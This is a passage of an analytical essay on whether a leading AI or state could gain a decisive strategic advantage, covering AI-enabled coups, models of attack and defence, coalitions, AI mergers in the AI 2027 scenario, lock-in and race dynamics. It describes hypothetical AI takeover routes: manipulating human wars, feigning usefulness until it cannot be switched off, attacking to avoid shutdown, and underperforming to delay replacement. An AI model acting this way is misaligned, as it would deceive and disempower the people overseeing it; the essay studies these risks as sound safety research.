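Control of one strong state would still not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, because other nuclear powers would keep their weapons, governments and AI programmes. But the new rulers would have much of what they needed to go further, including an army, a tax system and perhaps most of the world's AI chips. They could also supply the coordination that Davidson's economic route requires. A small group whose AI systems ran the government and much of the economy could stop companies from selling valuable technology abroad, which an elected American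 government might struggle to do.

A coup could also make that route harder. The United States and its allies together produce more than half of world output, but the United States alone produces about a quarter. If its allies refused to deal with the new rulers, the country would fall below the threshold for outgrowing everyone else, unless AI had already greatly increased its share.

The plotters would depend heavily on their AI as well. They would have to give it control over weapons and officials, and remove many of the people who could notice if it misbehaved. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup might put it in charge instead of the plotters.

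### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system wouldn't need its own army to take over. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader compares the problem to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated a state of millions. Others object that the Spanish had help from European diseases and many local allies. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between groups of people, with the AI advising one side or secretly manipulating events, and somehow in charge when the fighting ended.

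The war in his example would be between people who believed they were fighting for themselves. The AI might also avoid war and make itself useful to a company or government until nobody could safely switch it off.

A leading AI could do terrible damage long before it could rule. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* uses the term *major strategic advantage* for an advantage, technological or otherwise, that is large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. An AI that could design and release a deadly virus might have such an advantage even if it couldn't run a power grid or defend its data centres afterwards. By this definition, the governments with the largest nuclear arsenals probably have one already.

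A selfish ruler would usually have little reason to start a disaster it could not control. An AI might act anyway if it expected its developers to shut it down or replace it with a system that had different goals. Suppose it had a 10% chance of taking over now and almost none later. If it cared only about its own goals, and failure would leave it no worse off than waiting, it would do better to try. Most such attempts would fail, but some failures could still kill millions of people. Showing that no AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore would not rule out a catastrophe.

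The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that humans could also lose power to many AI systems, none of which could take over alone. The systems might agree to act together, or they might seize power at about the same time without any agreement, for example because similar training had given them similar goals. If a thousand AI systems each took control of a different company or government agency, people could lose control of all of them even though no system controlled more than one. Competition might also gradually push people out of power without any deliberate takeover.

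The AIs would then have defeated humanity, but none would have a decisive advantage over the others. They would still have to divide up the world, and they could have the same reasons to arm, cheat and fight as the powers they had replaced.

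## Would rivals defend themselves in time?

A leader that tries to disable its rivals has to finish before they can protect themselves. It has a head start, but carrying out a takeover may take much longer than defending against one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this contest in *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 paper that was still a draft in July 2026.

### The lag-attack-defence model

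The model has two AI systems, both of which seek power and act without human control. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends itself as soon as it can. An attack means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence. Four lengths of time decide who succeeds:

- *Lag time* is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- *Takeoff time* is how long a system needs, once it exists, to start acting on its own and become able to plan an attack or a defence. (This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a takeoff can end before the system is superintelligent.)
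- *Attack time* is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- *Defence time* is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and carry out its defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The follower's defence is ready after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. The leader therefore wins if

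takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it drops out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

When rivals are three months behind the leader and need two months to mount a defence, the leader wins if it can attack in less than five months. This holds whether the takeoff lasts a week or ten years, because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally.

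Bostrom thought the course of a takeoff did matter. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, which Bostrom says would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, this lead is no better than any other six-month lead, because an attack succeeds if and only if the rival has no defence, however far apart the two are in capability.

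A fast takeoff can still help the leader indirectly, because a more capable system plans both attacks and defences faster while the lag stays the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example of the reverse, in which slower attacks and defences help the follower. If an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the leader wins narrowly, because the attack is complete at 100 and the defence at 101. If a shortage of resources makes both take 50% longer, the attack is complete at 150, but the follower is safe from 126.

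Takeoff time also matters if it differs between the two systems. If a follower finished its takeoff two months faster by copying the leader, the effect would be the same as shortening the lag by two months. Spending two extra months on making its AI safe would set a project back by the same amount.

### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows how long an attack or a defence would take, but two comparisons settle the outcome without exact values. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins even if there is almost no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader wins before the follower has finished its takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to turn rough beliefs about the six possible orderings into a minimum probability of a unipolar outcome:

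| Longest to shortest | Probability in their example | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The orderings in which the leader is certain to win have a combined probability of 92%. The leader could also win in some of the remaining 8%. For example, if a rival is six days behind and then needs five days to defend itself, an attack that takes ten days succeeds one day before the defence is ready.

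The 92% is an illustrative figure, not a forecast, for someone who expects the lag to last months but attacks and defences to take only days. Cases where the lag is longer than the attack account for 91 of the 92 percentage points. Someone who expects a slow takeover will get a very different answer. If the leader first needed a missile defence that took 18 months to build, a rival eight months behind would have ten months to prepare a defence after its own takeoff.

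Given a probability distribution for each time, the model gives the exact probability that the leader wins. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the times follow normal distributions (bell curves). The lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and their standard deviations (a measure of spread) are 3, 3 and 1. On average, the defence is therefore ready 12 units of time before the attack. If the times are independent, the standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is at least about 2.75 standard deviations below its average, and the probability of that is 0.3%. In another example, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and the leader is almost certain to win.

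Both results are extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. In the first example, increasing the standard deviations for the lag and the attack from 3 to 10 would raise the leader's chance from 0.3% to about 20%. The real uncertainty about how long a takeover would take is probably even greater.

### Dropping the assumptions

The basic model assumes that there are only two AI systems, that both know which is ahead, and that the leader always attacks. It also assumes that they meet only once, that neither knows what the other has decided, and that they can't make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax several of these assumptions themselves.

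If attacking is a choice, the leader attacks only when it expects to gain by it. Let *V* be the value of victory to the leader, *F* the value of a failed attack, and *N* the value of not attacking. The leader then attacks if it thinks its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*)

If victory is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking 20 and failure 0, a 20% chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile. If retaliation makes failure worth −300, the leader needs an 80% chance. A leader that was 92% sure of success, as in the earlier example, would hold back only if failure were worth −900 or less.

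Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, and peace to be worth only somewhat more than a failed attack. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They also expect the follower to defend itself even with little hope of success, because disempowerment would be so much worse for it than wasted effort. Their ranking fits two AI systems that can do little to each other except hack, but it fits nuclear powers much less well, since a failed first strike could be far worse than peace.

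The follower might also attack. If the leader is preparing a defence, the follower's attack succeeds when the lag plus the attack time is less than the defence time. With a lag of three months, an attack time of two and a defence time of six, the follower would win after five months, a month before the leader's defence was ready. This gives the leader another reason to strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the follower would usually defend itself instead, because the leader could disable it before its attack was ready.

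An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader, an attack takes eight months and a defence takes three. The leader can then win, but the follower cannot. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower has at most a 50% chance of success. It also has to worry that a rival is about to attack it. This uncertainty is realistic, since companies keep some of their best models private.

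Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest deliberately increasing the uncertainty, but uncertainty could also make a leader overconfident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that governments may misjudge their chances of winning, particularly in a crisis, when they have little time and huge amounts of AI-generated data to deal with.

More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat every one of them. It also has to divide its resources, so each attack may take longer. If it has a 90% chance of beating each rival and the outcomes are independent, it has a 59% chance of beating all of them if there are five and a 35% chance if there are ten. But the outcomes would not be independent if all the rivals used the same vulnerable software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect variety among AI systems to protect them.

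The model's all-or-nothing attacks are harder to defend. Economists who study conflict often make the chance of victory depend on each side's strength. In one formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, the leader's chance is

*C*₁^*m*/(*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower use in the conflict, and *m* sets how much an advantage matters. A leader that uses twice as much as the follower has a 67% chance of winning if *m* = 1 and a 97% chance if *m* = 5. If *C* stands for capability instead, the shape of the takeoff matters again, because a fixed lag in time can produce very different ratios of capability. Nobody has measured *m* for a conflict between advanced AI systems.

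Repeated attempts could help either side. If failing did it little harm, a leader with a 10% chance per attempt would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But its rivals would also learn from each failure that they were under threat and what they needed to repair.

Rivals may also attack first. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and China could attack it before the project succeeded. The follower in the model cannot do this, because it can act only after its own takeoff. Human governments can act at any time, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that they could always eliminate a rival's AI programme.

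Two sides that could make a binding deal might avoid a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that they cannot make one, largely because the leader could later break any deal.

### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

The *offence-defence balance* is whether attack or defence is easier when both sides have equal resources. It matters a great deal in the model because if attacks are quicker than defences, the leader wins even if its rivals are only slightly behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is fairly likely, based on research about hacking. If attacker and defender both search the defender's software for flaws, but neither searches very hard, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker has a way in. But if both search hard enough to find nearly every flaw, the defender can repair almost all those the attacker could use.

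In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender have equally good AI and find each flaw independently with the same probability. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs to find just one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
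| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better AI on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A defender whose AI is almost as good as the attacker's may still be vulnerable. If the attacker finds 99.9% of flaws and the defender finds 99%, the attacker's chance returns to 63%. But if the defender has time to search again and finds 99% of the flaws it missed, the attacker's chance falls to about 1%.

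A second search wouldn't help if the weaker AI couldn't find certain kinds of flaw at all. An AI that is close behind the leader on average can still be far behind in the skill it needs most. Kimi K3's failure to fully exploit any of the browser flaws is an example.

The defender has other advantages. It can inspect its own code, disconnect its most important computers and keep offline copies of its models. Engineers can also start repairing flaws before any dangerous AI exists, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a defence head start. A leader that sold its best security tools would help its rivals defend themselves.

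Breaking into a rival's computers is also much easier than permanently disempowering the rival, which an attack has to do in the model. A leader might delete a rival's AI or quietly introduce errors into its training, but the rival could restore an old copy and start again. So evidence that hackers can break in quickly doesn't show that a takeover would be quick.

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that it usually takes less time to develop the means to resist domination than the means to dominate. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb test came in 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. A rival of a future AI leader would need only enough power to stop the leader, not enough to rule. Wu adds that the leader might not know about some of its rivals and so could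 not disable them.

### Could the rivals join forces?

A leader that is stronger than each of its rivals may be weaker than several of them together. If the leader has a strength of 1 and each of three rivals has 0.6, two rivals together have 1.2 and all three have 1.8. With *m* = 2 in the conflict formula, the leader has a 74% chance of winning against one rival, 41% against two and 24% against three.

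Allies rarely fight as well as a single power of the same size. If disagreements, delays and incompatible equipment reduce the three allies' combined strength by more than 44%, they are weaker than the leader. They must also unite early. If the leader defeats one rival and takes over its resources, the leader's strength rises to 1.6, against a combined 1.2 for the remaining two. The leader could gain the same advantage without fighting by offering one rival a share of the winnings to join it.

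Fast growth leaves less time to form an alliance. If all four powers grow at the same exponential rate, the coalition stays 1.8 times as strong as the leader. But if the leader doubles its strength every three months and the rivals double theirs every six, the leader overtakes all three combined after about five months.

Superexponential growth can have the same effect even if everyone is on the same curve. On the β = 2 curve, where capability would become infinite at a date *T*, a leader four months ahead is 1.67 times as capable as each rival (a ratio of 1 to 0.6) six months before *T*. Two months before *T*, it is three times as capable as each rival, so it equals all three combined. The rivals have the four months between those dates to unite and act. If the leader were only one month ahead, the same change in the ratio would take one month.

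Governments often take longer than that to respond to a threat. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI might change the balance of power, gives the example of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. After a defector revealed it, two years passed before foreign governments carried out inspections. The essay also describes a hypothetical leader whose secret project is discovered and who offers small concessions to delay a response for a few more months. AI advisers might help governments react faster, but the governments would still have to trust one another.

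International relations scholars call joining forces against the strongest power *balancing*. European states did it against Louis XIV and Napoleon. But balancing is itself a social dilemma, and it can fail because each state hopes that others will do it instead. In the example above, any two rivals can outmatch the leader, so each would prefer to let the other two take the risk. Weak states may also join the strongest one, either for a share of the gains or to avoid becoming its next target.

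States tend to respond to threats as well as to power. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was much stronger than any other country, yet most of its allies stayed with it. An AI leader that seemed friendly, or that hid its strength, might meet little resistance until it was too late to stop it. In ancient China, the state of Qin used bribes and separate deals to keep its six rivals divided, and had conquered them all by 221 BC.

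In a race between only two powers, there is no third power to form a balancing coalition with the weaker one, so the weaker power has to rely on its own defences. If it has nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, those may be enough.

### Published judgements

The judgements in the table are hard to compare because writers assessing the likelihood of a single winner have usually answered different questions. Christiano also considered one route to a single winner, a sudden jump in the value of being good at AI research. He thought this "not too likely", and that better communication could make it even less likely.

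| Source | Date | Outcome judged | Condition | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | The leading project gains a decisive advantage | Progress speeds up after the crossover | Possible even if the takeoff isn't fast |
| Christiano | 2014 | Someone gains a decisive advantage | No very fast change in capability | Little reason to expect it |
| Kokotajlo | 2019 | One project is able to gain a decisive advantage | Gradual takeoff | At least 30%, though he later rejected his main argument |
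| Wu | 2022 | Several AIs compete and none can control the others | AIs already hold power | A possibility that cannot be ruled out |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | 2023 | One superintelligence defeats the others | At least one power-seeking AI exists, and the model's assumptions hold | Tentatively likely |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | 2025 or later | One nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it to control the future | Someone builds superintelligence | About 17% |

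Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classes the slowdown ending as unipolar and the race ending as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. The scenario describes how these outcomes could come about, not how likely a single winner is.

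The essay gets its 17% by multiplying two guesses: a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for a unipolar outcome, and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt will avoid catastrophe. For a multipolar outcome, the guesses are one-third and three in four, which gives 25%. The remaining 58% is the chance of existential catastrophe.

The essay defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no nation has a decisive advantage before the end of the century. But in one of its multipolar stories, a country gains such an advantage and then gives it up. The 17% is therefore the chance that a nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it, so the chance that one gains it at all should be higher.

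The essay's figures imply that if humanity avoids catastrophe, there is a 40% chance of one dominant nation and a 60% chance of several powers. The figures don't cover how many AI systems would rule after a catastrophe, so the total chance of a single dominant power, human or AI, could be anywhere from 17% (if there were always several) to 75% (if there were always one).

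## Would a decisive advantage produce a singleton, and could one form without it?

A party that could take over the world might choose not to. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, and he describes two ways it could have used the bomb to create a singleton. It could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear programme, or it could have offered its monopoly to a stronger United Nations that had the power to stop every country from building nuclear weapons.

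The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government tried a version of the peaceful option, the Baruch Plan. An international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium, and no great power could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.

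Bostrom argues that the United States did not use force mainly because, even with a nuclear monopoly, conquering the world by nuclear war would have required an almost unthinkable sacrifice of lives, money and political support. Wu's simpler explanation is that the American lead was too small to dominate the Soviet Union. If Wu is right, the case provides little evidence about restraint, because the United States had no decisive advantage.

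The case does show that an unused advantage can expire. The United States was unwilling to attack and failed to get an agreement, and four years later it had a nuclear rival.

### Why an AI might be less restrained

Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive advantage and argues that most of them would restrain an AI less.

People usually value extra resources less as they get more. Few people would bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. In both gambles, the average result equals what the gambler started with, so an AI that valued resources in exact proportion to their amount would accept either one if the odds were slightly better.

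Suppose a power with a quarter of the world's resources can launch an attack that will win it everything or lose it everything. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, a 25% chance of success is enough to make the attack worthwhile. If the value it places on resources rises only with their square root, it needs a 50% chance. If it thinks a quarter of the world is 90% as good as the whole, it needs a 90% chance.

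People also follow rules other than getting as much as possible. They settle for what is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, or do what their role seems to require. Uncertainty also holds them back, since even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to see the likely results of a takeover more clearly.

Conspirators must also worry about one another. As in Davidson's shrinking trade alliance, a smaller group of the winners could later turn on the rest, so each conspirator has a reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that acted as a single agent would not have this problem.

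Finally, better technology could make a takeover much easier and less harmful. Bostrom imagines a country that can disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down their arms. Such abilities would tempt a human government as well as an AI.

The other restraints depend on how developers build and train the AI. They might train it to settle for results that are good enough, or to refuse to seize power even when that would serve its other goals. Wu accepts that AI systems may lack many human inhibitions, but argues that an AI with several objectives has to balance them, and that the best balance might not involve controlling the world.

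Having several objectives does little to stop an AI from seeking power, because power helps with most objectives. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, an American AI called Agent-4 has conflicting drives and cannot tell which are its real goals. It postpones the question and designs a successor, Agent-5, to gather power and eliminate threats, so that Agent-4 can pursue whatever it turns out to want. The scenario is fiction, but the reasoning would make sense for many mixtures of goals, though not for an AI that strongly objected to seizing power.

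In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would take this step so readily. It might refuse to build a successor whose goals it could not guarantee, and deliberately do poor work to delay its own replacement. In that case uncertainty would restrain an AI too, at least until it learned to pass on its goals reliably.

An AI that is waiting for a safer time to seize power may look restrained. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup early on, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it spends months making itself useful to officials instead.

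If people still control the AI, their inhibitions matter more. A president might be satisfied with running one country, or refuse to kill millions of people. But a leader with obedient AI systems would need fewer accomplices, and so would have less reason to fear betrayal. Fear of rivals could also lead someone with no wish to rule the world to use the advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes how a state with a large lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while building an economic and eventually a military advantage.

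If the holder of a decisive advantage wants only security, it might still form a singleton, without anything that looks like conquest. Bostrom describes a barely noticeable kind of singleton, and one participant in Grace's reading group suggests that it might do little more than sabotage dangerous AI projects or contain the systems they produce. This makes the step from advantage to singleton more likely than the American example suggests.

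### Singletons by agreement

A singleton could also form without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, citing the long growth of human organisations from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies. Much of that growth came through conquest, so it is not particular evidence that a singleton would form by agreement. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and he thought another catastrophe could increase support for a stronger institution. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while widespread cryptography might make some kinds harder.

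A treaty creates a singleton only if some body can enforce it against every member. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for the United States, China and other major powers to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, so the deal would preserve more than one power. It would move towards a singleton if its inspectors gained the authority and strength to shut down any project, including those of the strongest members.

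The self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom describes could spread without a treaty, but only if people can tell who is following it. Suppose everyone gives outsiders a benefit of 1, followers of the code give one another 3, and each follower loses 0.5 by following it. If a share *s* of the population follows the code, a follower gets 1 + 2*s* − 0.5 on average and an outsider gets 1, so people gain by joining once more than a quarter of the population has joined. But if outsiders can pass as followers 80% of the time, they get 1 + 1.6*s* on average, and joining leaves a person worse off even when everyone else has joined.

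Shared values could make enforcement unnecessary, but only if the parties want the same outcome for the world. Two dictators who each want to rule everything have similar values but would still have reason to fight. Competition might produce this kind of similarity among AI systems. In a January 2026 essay on worlds with many AIs, the blogger Beren discusses the fear that systems devoted to copying themselves will crowd out the rest. The survivors would have similar values, but each would try to fill the world with its own copies.

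### When rival AIs merge

Two AIs with different goals could replace themselves with a common successor that serves both. This happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, privately agree to support each other's interests against humanity. After the United States and China build up huge arsenals, the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them.

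Suppose two AIs, A and B, will fight over 100 units of resources unless they reach a deal. A has a 60% chance of winning, B has a 40% chance, and the war would destroy 20 units. If they fight, A can expect 60% of the remaining 80 units, or 48, and B can expect 32. If they instead merge into a successor that devotes 60 units to A's goals and 40 to B's, A gets 12 units more than it could expect from war, and B gets 8 more.

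A 60/40 merger is one of many deals that both AIs would prefer to war. A would accept any share above 48 and B any share above 32, so A's share could be anything between 48 and 68. If they equally divide the 20 units saved by avoiding war, A gets 58 and B gets 42. If A can convince B that it will walk away from anything less, it might get close to 68. The singleton's goals therefore depend on how the two AIs solve this bargaining problem.

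They also have to translate the shares into a goal for the successor. Suppose they tell it to maximise 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, where *a* and *b* are the resources devoted to each side's goals. Each unit adds more to this total if it goes to A, so the successor would give A all 100 units. Maximising 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b* instead would produce the intended 60/40 split, because the logarithm makes each extra unit count for less the more a side already has.

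Gatlen finds the deal in the scenario implausible because the two AIs have very unequal power and would have trouble negotiating. But the weaker AI can accept a smaller share, so unequal power does not rule out a deal in this example. Disagreement about who would win a war is a bigger obstacle. If war destroys 20 of the 100 units of resources, and A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning while B thinks it has a 60% chance, they expect 56 and 48 units from fighting, and no division of the 100 units can satisfy both. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 125%. If one AI is so strong that a war would destroy only 1 unit, they must add up to less than about 101%, which leaves hardly any room for error. Gatlen's objection is therefore strongest when the leader could win with little destruction.

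Even a successful merger may follow an arms race. Suppose two AIs, A and B, will divide 100 units according to their chances of winning a conflict, which are 60% and 40%. Either can first spend 5 of those units on weapons to raise its chance by ten percentage points. If only A does this, it gets 70% of the remaining 95 units, or 66.5, instead of 60. If only B does, it gets 47.5 instead of 40. If both do, their chances stay at 60% and 40%, and they get 54 and 36. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both arm and both end up worse off than if neither had.

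The handover is also dangerous, because either side could cheat halfway through. *AI 2027* suggests that both sides replace their systems gradually while monitoring each other. Suppose they start with 100 units of computing power each, and one breaks the treaty when 30% of its computers run the new AI. It has 70 units left, against its rival's 100 plus the 30 of its own that run the new AI. The new AI would also hunt for hidden data centres. This protection is weakest early on, when few computers have switched, and it works only if both sides can verify that the new AI will enforce the treaty.

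People may have no real part in such a bargain. Officially, Consensus-1 exists to help both countries flourish, but it inherits the distorted goals of the two AIs that designed it, and it kills almost everyone in 2030. In a variant, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), three American companies are a month apart. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog describes that scenario's Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter that enforces a treaty designed by humans, and doubts that the humans would stay in charge. Staying in charge would depend on whether they could check the successor's design without relying on the AIs whose interests were at stake.

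### What a singleton could settle

Bostrom names four problems that may be impossible to solve while many independent powers run the world: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality and harmful evolution. A singleton could solve them, but it might choose not to.

Arms races waste resources even if nobody fights. A central power can remove the reason for them by inspecting everyone and protecting those who disarm. But a dictator who ruled as a singleton might prefer to preserve an arms race among several armed forces, so that they could not unite against him.

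Space settlers who can claim whatever they reach first have a reason to use extra resources to travel faster. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this race in 1998, and Bostrom draws from that work the prediction that competing colonists would use up much of what they were trying to claim. A singleton could allocate territory in advance and let ships travel more slowly, with fewer resources. But a singleton that wanted to expand as fast as possible, or feared meeting aliens, might use the same resources even without a rival on Earth.

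Inequality depends most on how the singleton forms. Bostrom worries that a state, a small group or one person will gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. A world government already in place could prevent this or share out the gains. If whoever gains the advantage forms the singleton, it may be built on that inequality. Beren points out that under a singleton, people would keep their property only as long as the singleton allowed it.

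Evolution can do harm when what spreads fastest isn't what anyone values. Suppose half of all AI systems reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while the other half spend some of their income on helping people and grow by 9%. After 500 years, the helpful systems' share falls from 50% to about 1%. A singleton could tax the faster systems until both kinds grew equally fast. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that a singleton might only need to hold back such pressures. But a singleton that valued growth above all else would have no reason to intervene.

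A singleton would create dangers of its own, because no outside society could rescue people from a bad one or show them an alternative.

### What would make a singleton last

How much these choices matter depends on how long the singleton lasts. *What is lock-in* quotes a definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, under which the values of a singleton run by artificial general intelligence are locked in if they do not change over time. Lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth.

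Past regimes have ended because rulers died, successors wanted different things, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Even a regime with only a 1% chance of falling each year has just an even chance of surviving for 69 years. To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in 1.4 million a year.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make such stability possible. An AI need not age. It can store a detailed digital record of its values, keep copies in many places, compare them and repair any that have changed. AI systems with the same values could also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, which would remove much of the danger of rebellion. The three conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution of this kind and gave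 it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Copying is the easiest part of the argument to check. Suppose the system keeps 11 copies of the values, compares them every week, and restores any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each week and the errors are independent, the chance that six or more fail in the same week is about one in two billion, or roughly 2% over a million years.

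A shared flaw would be more dangerous than random damage. If all 11 copies contained the same vague instruction, comparing them would not reveal the problem, and the AI might gradually change how it interprets the instruction. The singleton would also have to replace its systems with better ones without changing their goals, which is the problem Agent-4 faces. Otherwise, it would have to give up improvements or let its values drift.

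Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he calls lock-in a weak point of his case in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it was backed only by Riedel's informal notes, not a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller argument, but it is about what would be feasible, and no institution has come close to testing it.

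A long-lived singleton does not have to lock in its original values. A democratic world government could prevent anyone from overthrowing it and still let its citizens change its aims by vote. But a merged AI like the one in the worked example might keep the 60/40 split for as long as it existed, because neither of the original AIs would be there to renegotiate.

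## What social dilemmas arise before anyone has won?

A singleton could stop an arms race, but none exists while people are still racing to create one. During that race, developers have to decide how careful to be, and governments have to decide whether to let a rival pull ahead. Both decisions are harder for those who expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, as some do. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

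### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are building a very powerful AI, and each can be cautious or race. A disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 10% if both are cautious, 30% if only one races, and 50% if both race. If there is no disaster, a lone racer wins 90% of the time, while developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win. The table shows each developer's average payoff if the prize is worth 100 units.

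| Choices | Winner takes all 100 | Winner gets 60, loser gets 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 45 each | 45 each |
| One races | 63 for the racer, 7 for the other | 40.6 for the racer, 29.4 for the other |
| Both race | 25 each | 25 each |

If the winner takes everything, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a cautious rival, each side gets 63 by racing and 45 by being cautious. Against a racing rival, it gets 25 by racing and 7 by being cautious. Both sides therefore race and get 25 each, although they would each have got 45 if both had been cautious.

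If the winner gets only 60 units, the dilemma disappears. Against a cautious rival, racing yields 40.6 units and caution yields 45. Against a racing rival, racing yields 25 and caution yields 29.4. With these risks, caution is better whatever the other developer does, as long as the winner gets less than about 68 units.

Developers act on what they expect, so if both wrongly believe that the winner will take everything, they will still race and run a 50% risk of disaster. An agreement to share the gains could remove the reason to race, but only if they believe that the winner will honour it.

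The developers' choices also depend on how likely they think disaster is. When the winner takes everything, racing against a cautious rival is the better choice as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%. Suppose the chance is 60% if one developer races and 80% if both do. Against a cautious rival, racing then yields 36 and caution yields 45. Against a racing rival, racing still does better, yielding 10 rather than 4. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to race only if it expects the other to.

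Some writers hope to convince governments that a race would be this dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theoretic paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who conclude that racing to superintelligence would make war between great powers and loss of control more likely. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo discusses Richard Ngo's similar view that talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story, because a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Even if both governments accepted this, each would still need assurance that the other was holding back.

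### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

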